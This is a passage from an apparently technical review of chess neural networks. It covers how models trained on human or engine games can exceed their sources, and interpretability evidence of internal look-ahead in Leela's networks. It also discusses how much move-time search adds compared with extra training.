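In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, which was usually more than gave any particular wrong answer, because the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities.

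To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert its own areas of knowledge. They varied how strongly the experts kept to those areas when writing. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, a model trained on writing from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. The model did best when experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

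Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know that a person lives in a certain city, and another that the city is in a certain country, but neither can say which country the person lives in. The model trained on all the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of such combinations in which a single expert knew both facts. It correctly answered 34% of questions that required facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers are common. Its accuracy rose to more than 60% when it could write down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

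These mechanisms are harder to tell apart in chess. Under the taxonomy, any position absent from the training data tests generalisation, and that includes most positions after the opening. Yet in such a position a network may only need to recognise a familiar kind of blunder, which is closer to denoising. *Out-of-distribution Tests* credits the rating-capped networks with both mechanisms and describes the networks as combining different players' strengths into new and better strategies. The experiment doesn't support that description, because Zhang and colleagues compared ratings and average move quality and did not look for strategies absent from the data.

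Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability, or that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. A vote can select a good move only if that move already has more probability than each alternative. If players rated below 1000 almost never find a certain kind of sacrifice, an accurate model of their play will give it very little probability, and lowering the temperature will make it even rarer.

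Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery. One could test for it by collecting positions where players below the cap almost never find the winning move, then checking whether a network trained on their games plays it more often.

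## Whether the networks look ahead internally

Strong play alone can't show whether a network calculates what happens next or only recognises what usually works, so researchers have examined the activations inside networks as the networks choose a move. Nearly all of this work concerns Leela's policy networks, which can play without search but learned to predict the results of searches.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network might choose the knight move simply because sacrifices near a trapped king often win. If it instead represents the later rook move and chooses the sacrifice because of that move, it is planning.

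### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer Leela network that had learned by supervised training on searches guided by an earlier Leela network. The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations for the move's starting and ending squares. The team guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations for those moves' squares.

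The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for those that were hard to solve by intuition. It discarded any puzzle in which a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. It kept only puzzles in which the main network gave every correct move at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, with a probability of at least 50% from the tiny network. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

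### Swapping activations between two positions

The team first used activation patching, which involves replacing part of a network's internal state and measuring how the output changes. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The alteration had to push the main network's probability for the right move below 10% while hardly affecting the tiny network. This picked out changes that matter for reasons a weak player would miss. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, on the same file as the rook's destination.

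The team then ran the main network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

In layer 10, swapping the activations on the square where the player's follow-up would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

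In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the first move's destination mattered most, because the network computes the move's score from it. The importance of h4 in the middle layers is harder to explain without look-ahead, because no piece moves there until White's next turn.

Swapping activations on the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, but they are unsure.

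### Cutting connections between squares

Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. A head assigns each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that determines how much information passes from one to the other. When the team patched the heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. It often passed information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination (h4 to g6 in the example).

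The team tested this by setting that single weight to zero, a method called ablation. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. But the single weight mattered less in most puzzles, so the network probably has other ways to pass on the same information.

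Another ablation tested whether the network works out what a future move would achieve. The team found 78 of the 360 heads whose weights follow how a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the team stopped the rook heads from passing information from the rook's destination to any square except the one the rook would come from. The network could then still represent the rook's move, but the rook heads could no longer pass on what the rook would attack from its new square.

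In 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had solutions that continue beyond the follow-up, this lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece, or information from a random square, made little difference. These heads probably have many simpler uses too, but the experiment is the team's best evidence that the network examines the consequences of a future move.

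### Reading the follow-up from the activations

The team also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up would land. If $t_1$ is the first move's destination and $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, the probe's probability that the follow-up will land on $y$ is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. Training on 70% of the puzzles sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$, and the other 30% serve as the test. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe could not have computed the follow-up by itself.

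A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the argument depends on the patching and ablation results. These show that changing the information about the follow-up changes the move the network chooses now.

### How the choice of puzzles limits the conclusion

Jenner and colleagues had a good reason to study only puzzles that the network solved. When it chooses a wrong move, nobody knows which continuation it might have considered, and therefore which squares to test. Because of this choice, the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, where many positions are quiet, or what happens when it fails. The team does not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

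The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%. For L12H12 the result was reversed, and the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

A sceptic could also argue that the network has learned a large number of two-move combinations as templates, each with a slot for the square the follow-up move goes to. A network using such templates might pass all of the tests. It would still represent a future move and use it to choose the present one, which is enough to count as planning. But recalling a familiar combination is a much more modest ability than working out a new one, and the experiments don't clearly distinguish the two.

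### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the same network and found traces of moves further ahead, "up to seven moves". This count includes both players' moves and starts with the one about to be played, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth.

The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the destination of the player's third move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the fourth move, the effect was small, and a probe predicted the destination only slightly better than it did on a random network. Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

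The results also depended heavily on the type of position. A future move had the largest effect when the opponent had just captured the piece the player last moved, as in a sacrifice, and the smallest when the player was going to capture the piece the opponent had just moved. This ordering held for the player's second and third moves and, less clearly, for the fourth. The network therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms for moves at different distances, though a few types of puzzle did not fit the pattern.

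Attention head L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and head L12H17 in the same layer mattered more when it did not. In short puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a new square, no single head stood out. A general search procedure would treat these cases alike, so the network looks more like a collection of specialised mechanisms, some of which work at several depths.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. The test required positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation after each. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the destination square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

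The experiment is good evidence that the network represents the continuations of two moves at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them, beyond giving each a score. One would expect this result from a player that compares two plans, but the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so anything that makes one of two leading moves less attractive automatically makes the other more likely. The effects were also smaller than in the experiments with one line, and the groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group shown.

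Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is truly planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

### Tracing a whole decision

With patching and probing, researchers have to choose which squares and heads to test. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes an attempt to follow the calculation through an entire network, Leela's BT4. The team trained a simpler substitute for each attention and feed-forward component. Each substitute splits the component's work into 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opponent's knight is here" or "an opponent's rook defends this square".

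The team then changed the strength of individual features and recorded the effects on later features and move probabilities. It used these effects to build a map, called a reasoning pathway, for each candidate move.

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The mate works because a bishop on d3 guards the queen and Black's rook does not defend h7. Three features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and cutting those connections lowered the mate's probability to 23.4%. When the team made the network treat h7 as defended by the rook, the probability fell to 9.3%.

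The network gave the mate a probability of only 28.8% because of a white pawn on g2 that played no part in it. Suppressing the feature that detected the pawn raised the probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. The team attributes this to the pawn making White's queen and king seem secure, which led the network to keep its defensive setup rather than attack.

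This example shows tactical reasoning about pieces and squares, but a mate in one requires no look-ahead beyond the move itself. A mate in two with the same moves as the knight puzzle is more relevant. In BT4, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features carried that information back to g6. This agreement with Jenner and colleagues is useful because BT4 is larger than the network they studied and the method didn't require the team to guess in advance where to look, but it rests on only one position.

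The team also compared the pathways of the network's top two moves in many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each. On average, the two pathways shared about 13 features, or 7% of the combined set. When the network was confident in its choice, they shared only about 3. Suppressing a feature affected later features in its own pathway much more than those in the other.

The team describes this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves, which fits Cruz's finding that the network can represent two lines. However, much of the separation may come from the network's design, since it calculates each move's score from the activations on that move's two squares. The substitutes also account for more than 60% of the variation in each component's output, but not all of it, so they may miss some of the calculation.

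BT4's puzzle results suggest the limits of its ability. It solved 99.6% of mates in one and 97.0% of mates in two, but only 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. A player that searched every line to the depth of the mate would solve them all.

### Reading out a move at every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025; version of November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied what happens when the network examined by Jenner and colleagues gets a puzzle wrong. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would make if it stopped at a given layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers, kept the rescaling steps that the output stage depends on, and read the move probabilities as usual.

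They then had these partial networks play one another, with each always making its most probable move.

| Last active layer | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, hardly changes in the middle ones and jumps in the last three. The middle layers may hold information in a form that the output stage can't yet decode, in which case these ratings understate what those layers have computed.

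Until the last few layers, the network's ranking of moves bears almost no relation to its final ranking. In one puzzle, Black mates in two by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then moving a rook to h6. Queen moves ranked highest from the input alone, and captures ranked highest in the first few layers. The sacrifice ranked first at layer 6, but a losing queen check had overtaken it by layer 9. At layer 12, the rook move to h6 ranked first, which is the right follow-up played one move too soon. The full network gave the sacrifice 88%.

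### Solutions that later layers discard

In some puzzles, the right move ranks first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. The full network solved 88.6% of DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles, and the team's other figures imply that about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. Four other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles.

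This alone doesn't prove that the network found the solution by looking ahead. Each layer ranks some move first, so one of them may be right by luck. The team therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles, which it selected using Jenner and colleagues' filters, except that the full network had to get the first move wrong. After the correct first move was played for it, the network also had to give each of its later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. This produced 8,648 positions.

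Look-ahead appeared to work much as it does in puzzles the network solves. Patching the follow-up move's destination square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe could predict the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the positions, cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowered the right move's probability more than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In one mate in two, cutting that single connection lowered the probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

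Information about the follow-up therefore supported the right move even though the network chose another. In 63.4% of the positions, the right move still ranked first just before the final feed-forward step, the last calculation before the output stage.

The value output also disagreed with the policy. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the positions after the right move and after the network's chosen move, the network gave the right move's position the better chance of winning in 97.0% of cases. This fits the finding that Leela's networks play better when they choose moves by value. But the comparison requires running the network again on each new position, so it doesn't show that this evaluation was available when the policy selected the move.

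The policy is trained to match the distribution of visits in a search, not to solve puzzles, so the team tested whether this target favoured the wrong moves in the forgotten puzzles. They ran Leela's training search on these puzzles. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search's visit distribution than the final output was. Training on these positions would have taught the network to find the solution, so its mistakes come from what it generalised from other positions.

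### The preference for safe play

In DeepMind's puzzle set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the larger set of 8,648 puzzles, most of the right moves are checks or captures, and the network replaces the right move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers are biased toward safe moves.

To measure this, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of a player's king. If $c(s)$ is the score for one of these features in position $s$, and layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for the feature is

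$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $s_m$ is the position after the move. This is the average change in the feature if the layer chose the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The team then tested whether this preference caused the mistakes. It used ordinary positions to calculate the direction of change in the activations that would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. It then shifted the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half their typical size. The network now solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which it had solved before. On DeepMind's puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Shifting the activations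 in random directions helped much less.

The experiment is strong evidence that the preference for safety contributes to these failures. But the push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the experiment doesn't show that the push only uncovers solutions the network had already found. Making a network favor riskier moves will help with puzzles in general, because so many of them have a sacrifice as the answer.

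For the same reason, the steered network might not play better. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network only on puzzles, it became better at tactics but much weaker in games. Although the final layer discards these solutions, the full network would, by the Elo formula, score about 97% against the version that stops one layer earlier.

### Having a plan and acting on it

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved, so look-ahead and good moves always occurred together in their data. In the forgotten puzzles, the network can represent the winning continuation and raise the right move's probability because of it, but still choose a different move because a general preference for safety outweighs that increase.

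A wrong move is weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead. Almost a quarter of the 8,648 failures were on mates in two, but this doesn't prove that the network can't see two moves ahead. Similarly, finding a planning process inside a network doesn't show how often that process determines the move.

Sandmann and colleagues go further and say that the network computes the correct solution and then fails to use it. The tests support the slightly weaker claim that the network represents the right follow-up and that this pushes it towards the right first move. They don't show that any part of the network represents the line as winning. The final layers may combine the results of look-ahead with general patterns learned in training, and give those patterns too much weight in unusual positions.

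Log loss could easily produce this balance, because favoring safe moves improves predictions in the many positions where sacrifices fail and worsens them only in the few where sacrifices work. Consistent with this, Miłosz and colleagues found that in the puzzles the network failed, the solution was often its second-ranked move.

### Networks that nobody has tested in this way

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained only to predict, so their results show that such training can produce some internal look-ahead. But the network learned from search results, which depend directly on what happens several moves later. We can't tell from these experiments whether a network would learn to look ahead from other kinds of data.

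None of these studies tested DeepMind's 270M model. Jenner and colleagues say it may look ahead internally because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, and Sandmann and colleagues say the conflict between look-ahead and general preferences may also occur in it. Both ideas are plausible, but the two networks learned different tasks. Leela's policy compares all the moves in a single pass, while DeepMind's network receives one move and predicts its value. The same methods should work on DeepMind's network with some changes, because it also has a token for every square.

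Existing work on networks that predict human moves concerns tactics and the choice of the current move. Litman's *Fork around and find out part 2* examines one attention head in the smallest Maia-3 network, set to predict very strong players. The head seemed to detect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. *Fork around and find out part 3* overturned this interpretation with tests on specially constructed positions. The head mainly made pointless knight moves less likely, and the earlier causal evidence had been misleading.

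The same caution applies to the research on Leela, because Jenner and colleagues and Cruz also infer what a head does from a particular selection of positions. Their case is stronger because several methods give consistent results and the main effects appear across thousands of puzzles. But the role of L12H12 depends so much on the type of puzzle that "moving information back from future moves" may describe only part of what it does.

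*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found that the early layers of a chess language model already pick out moves that its final layer ranks highly. In Leela, by contrast, the early rankings are nearly unrelated to the final ones. Both findings concern the present move, not future ones.

No test of this kind has established whether Maia-3, Allie or the rating-capped networks represent future moves and use them to choose a move. There is some reason to think they do, because Jacob and colleagues found that adding search improved predictions of human moves, especially those of stronger players. But the improvement was only about one percentage point, so training may only weakly favor look-ahead within the network. Running the same experiments on Maia-3 and the 191M Leela network could test this, since both use the Chessformer architecture but Maia-3 learned from human moves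 and the Leela network from search results.

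## What search at move time still adds

Leela and AlphaZero provide the cleanest measure of what search adds, because the same network can play with or without it. In their tournament, Ruoss and colleagues had each engine play by policy, by value, and with a search of 400 simulations, each examining one new position.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
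| AlphaZero, by policy | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 |
| AlphaZero, by value | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela, by policy | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 |
| Leela, by value | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 |
| DeepMind's 270M network | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 96% against its own policy and 93% against the version that plays by value. DeepMind's network was 412 points below Stockfish, which produced its labels, so it would score about 9% against Stockfish. That gap is a less direct measure of what search adds, because the network and Stockfish also differ in other ways.

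Much of this gap does not appear in puzzle scores. The 270M network and AlphaZero with search solve almost the same share of the puzzles, but AlphaZero's rating is 171 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 73% in games between them. Search raises the puzzle score of Leela's value player by less than four percentage points, because that player already solves nearly all the puzzles without it. Monroe and colleagues note that scores on this set are close to the maximum and suggest that the field may need new measures. Harder puzzles leave more room for improvement. In tests by Miłosz and colleagues, the 191M Leela network solved 93.9% of a large random sample of Lichess puzzles, but only 60.0% of those rated 2400 or higher.

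### How a search uses the predictions

A search like Leela's uses the same two predictions as the searchless players. It uses the policy to choose moves worth trying, applies the rules of the game to get the position after each move, and scores that position with the value output.

Suppose a player can capture a pawn or retreat a piece. The policy gives the capture 70% and the retreat 30%, but the opponent has a strong reply to the capture. To choose which move to examine, the program adds a bonus to each move's average value, using the formula that guides Leela's training searches. In this example, the formula's constant $c$ is 1, and an untried move has a value of 50%.

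| Simulation | Line examined | Value of the new position | Average for the capture | Average for the retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capture | 60% | 60% | – |
| 2 | Capture, strong reply | 20% | 40% | – |
| 3 | Retreat | 55% | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | Retreat, normal reply | 55% | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | Capture, strong reply, next move | 20% | 33% | 55% |

The first simulation agrees with the policy. In the second, the program continues from the position after the capture, and the policy, now applied from the opponent's side, proposes the strong reply. The capture's average drops to 40%. Before the third simulation, the two moves score

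$$\begin{aligned} \text{capture:}\quad & 0.40 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{3} \approx 0.73 \\ \text{retreat:}\quad & 0.50 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{1} \approx 0.92 \end{aligned}$$

so the program tries the retreat. If later positions keep receiving the same values, about 360 of 400 simulations will go to the retreat and only about 40 to the capture. The program then plays the retreat, although the policy preferred the capture by more than two to one.

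Search doesn't change the network's weights. It helps because the network evaluates the position after the reply more accurately than the one before it. But if the network also evaluates the later positions incorrectly, the search will repeat the error until some line goes deep enough to expose it.

### Is scoring every move already a search?

DeepMind's network scores each legal move before choosing one. Monroe and Chalmers say that a player of this kind emulates "a search of depth 1". In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) classify both the state-value and the action-value players as search.

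The description fits state-values better, because an action-value network never receives the position after the move and has to infer the move's effect. But this difference seems to matter little for strength, judging by DeepMind's comparison of the two.

Scoring every move adds much less than a real search. In DeepMind's tournament, it added 126 points to Leela compared with playing by policy, while a search with 400 simulations added 566. Scoring every move also added 38 points to Monroe and Chalmers' 240M network and 92 to the later 191M network, each time using about 20 times as much computation as playing by policy. These gains may not come entirely from looking one move ahead, because the policy and value outputs are trained on different labels.

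A one-move search also stops before the opponent replies. In the example above, it would give the capture 60% and the retreat 55%, so it would play the capture. The value estimate has to account for everything that follows, and these experiments test whether it can.

The objection also can't explain the strength of the best policy players, since the 191M network is rated above DeepMind's network even when it runs only once per move. Scoring every move doesn't always help, either. When Ye and colleagues trained small networks on 100,000 games, the state-value player, which scores every move, was rated 1078, while the policy player was rated 1467.

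Scoring every move can also be a poor use of time. In DeepMind's tests, Leela took as long to score every move as to run 400 simulations, and the simulations made it 440 points stronger. The times were equal partly because the team evaluated the moves one after another.

### Longer searches and better networks

Extra search improves play less as the search gets longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports ratings for a network with 6.3 million parameters at five search lengths, measured against versions of Stockfish limited to a fixed number of positions.

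| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The longer searches also examined several lines in parallel, so the table does not perfectly isolate the effect of search length. But even the last tenfold increase added 137 points, whereas a searchless player gains nothing from extra time.

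A much larger model gained less from search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer from Google DeepMind, trained on text records of chess and three other games. It can list the legal moves with a predicted value for each in one call. When it played the move with the highest value, its rating was 2923. Search raised this to 2988 with 100 simulations, 3157 with 1,000 and 3209 with 2,000.

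These ratings are on a different scale from those in DeepMind's earlier tournament, since the 270M network was rated 2926 here. Schultz and colleagues tied the scale to engine ratings from blitz games, and they warn that their searching players would be too slow for blitz. The first 100 simulations may have added so little because, even without search, the model already chooses its move using a value for every legal move.

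A weak network can also gain little from search if its values are poor. In tests by Ye and colleagues, 100 simulations raised a policy player's rating from 1075 to 1186 when the networks had trained on 10,000 games. With 100,000 training games, the rating rose only from 1467 to 1469, because the state-value network was much weaker than the policy and could do little to correct its choices. The players trained on 10,000 games stopped improving after about 50 simulations, so longer searches didn't solve the problem.

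Better predictions remain useful when a program searches. Monroe and colleagues compared their 191M network with an older convolutional network of almost the same size. Without search, the newer network was 278 points stronger by policy and 298 by value. When both networks ran inside the full Leela engine, its lead was 105 to 112 points at three time limits, over 2,000 games at each. The lead may have shrunk partly because about half of those games were draws.

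Engines with the new architecture went on to beat Stockfish in several online computer tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings from a standard list of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings come from games slower than blitz, so they are not comparable with the searchless ratings above.

### Training computation and move-time computation

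A developer can use extra computation for training, which happens once, or for search, which happens at every move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in the game of Hex. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then tested saved versions with searches of different lengths.

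On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training reduced the computation needed at move time by a factor of about 15. With that extra training, a player that had needed to examine 150 positions per move could reach the same strength by examining 10. This trade-off held until the search examined only one position. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less computation at move time than in training, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

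Whether extra training or search uses less compute overall depends on how many moves the player will make. Suppose the original training used as much compute as a million searched moves. Ten times as much training would add the equivalent of nine million searched moves, but each move would then use 14/15 less compute than with search, so total compute would be lower after about 9.6 million moves. The extra training could be worthwhile for a popular chess bot, but for a single match, search uses much less compute.

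The Hex result doesn't show that prediction can replace search altogether, because AlphaZero's method uses search to generate its training games. Monroe and colleagues describe generating these games as by far the most computationally intensive part of training. Much of the extra training computation in Hex was therefore also search, done before play, and the network's parameters store what it learned from that search.

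Replacing search with more training may also work less well in chess, at least for networks that are already strong. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, further training of the 6.3-million-parameter network brought diminishing gains, and continuing was expected to add only tens of points. The search-free self-play of Miłosz and colleagues added about 17 points. Neither project tried a much larger network with much more data, so these results don't establish an upper limit.

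Network size also affects how much search is needed to reach a given strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also describes a smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters, trained to imitate the larger one. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network was rated 2873, slightly below the larger network's 2925 with 1,000 simulations. The larger network has about 13 times as many parameters, so it probably reached this strength with several times less computation per move.

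Badanin reports that search raised the rating of ChessLFM, another recent chess model, from 1687 to 2001 but increased the model's time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Whether the higher rating is worth the extra time depends on how much time the player has.

### Predicting the search itself

A model can also do parts of the search by prediction. The model of Schultz and colleagues predicts the position after a move, so the search program doesn't need a separate program that knows the rules. The predicted positions were correct for practically all the Lichess puzzles tested and for 99.6% of randomly generated boards. The search program, which is outside the model, still decided which lines to examine.

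Schultz and colleagues then removed that program as well. They continued training the model on search trees written out as text, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. The model now writes candidate moves, replies and values, and then its final choice, in one call. In a sample of 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. Its strength rose with larger trees, up to four moves per position and two levels deep. In one example, the model's first choice was a move that did not win, but after writing out the replies it chose the only winning move.

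This model learned to search by predicting text, which is direct evidence that training on prediction can produce a planning process. But its training text contained the steps of the search, unlike the labels that DeepMind's and Leela's networks learned from.

Language models that reason in ordinary text before moving do something similar, with very uneven results. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language. By October, Badanin had measured one called QUEEN at 2354 on Stockfish's scale. Another, C1-4B, which had trained on chess problems rather than whole games, won none of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, so reasoning in text is evidently not enough by itself. These matches don't show how much of QUEEN's strength comes from its reasoning.

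DiffuSearch, the model of Ye and colleagues, predicts future moves and positions without writing out a search tree. Its training examples contain Stockfish's best move in a position, the next three moves of Stockfish's line and the positions between them. The model learns to fill in hidden parts of this sequence. During a game, it starts with the whole sequence hidden and fills it in over 20 passes, keeping its most confident guesses and revising the others. It can therefore change its first move after predicting later ones.

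With 7 million parameters and 100,000 training games, DiffuSearch was rated 1995 in a tournament where the ordinary policy network was rated 1467. It solved 58.5% of DeepMind's puzzles, compared with 20.8% for the policy network. Ye and colleagues call its method implicit search, and in their tests DiffuSearch was far stronger than the policy network with 100 simulations added.

Further tests with 10,000 games suggest where the improvement came from.

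| What the model learned to predict | Matches Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| The best move only | 22.1% |
| The best move and later moves, without positions | 15.1% |
| The best move, then random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| The best move, then random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| The best move, then Stockfish's moves and the resulting positions | 41.3% |

Most of the gain remained when the later moves were random, as long as the positions were the ones those moves produced. The gain seems to have come mainly from learning how moves change the board, and only slightly from training on good continuations. This weakens the comparison with search, which depends on finding the best replies.

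The comparison also used little data. DeepMind's 9M network, trained on 100 times as many games, solved 88.9% of the same puzzles without predicting future positions. Predicting future positions helped a small model learn from few games, but may help less when data are plentiful.

### The theoretical limit

Complexity theory limits searchless play on arbitrarily large boards, but not on the ordinary board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an $n \times n$ board is EXPTIME-complete if the number of pieces grows with the board and no rule ends long games early. Any method for deciding which side can force a win therefore needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with some power of $n$.

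A transformer of fixed size does much less computation. If it represents each square with one token, an $n \times n$ board has $n^2$ tokens. Attention compares every pair, so each layer takes roughly $n^4$ steps, and a fixed number of layers only multiplies this by a constant. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$, so no single network of this kind can give the exact value of every position on boards of every size. The same limit almost certainly applies to a network that only outputs the best move, although the theorem alone doesn't prove it.

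Adding a short search would not remove the limit. Running 400 simulations multiplies the computation by about 400 on any board, which is still far too little when $n$ is large. Only a search whose length grows exponentially with board size could guarantee perfect play, so the theorem gives no reason to expect Leela's usual search to play perfectly where a network alone could not.

On the ordinary board, $n$ is always 8. The number of positions is enormous but finite, even counting the history needed for the repetition and fifty-move rules. A table of perfect moves therefore exists in principle, and a large enough network could store it and play perfectly in a single pass. EXPTIME-completeness describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't rule this out for one fixed size.

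Such a network might have to be too large to build. A practical one would have to compress the table into a few hundred million or a few billion parameters without losing any decisive exceptions, and nobody knows whether chess is regular enough to allow that.

Hex is hard in general but manageable on a small board. Jones found that the training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step up in board size. On the 9×9 board, a model trained for just under three hours on one graphics card played almost perfectly with a search of only 64 positions per move.
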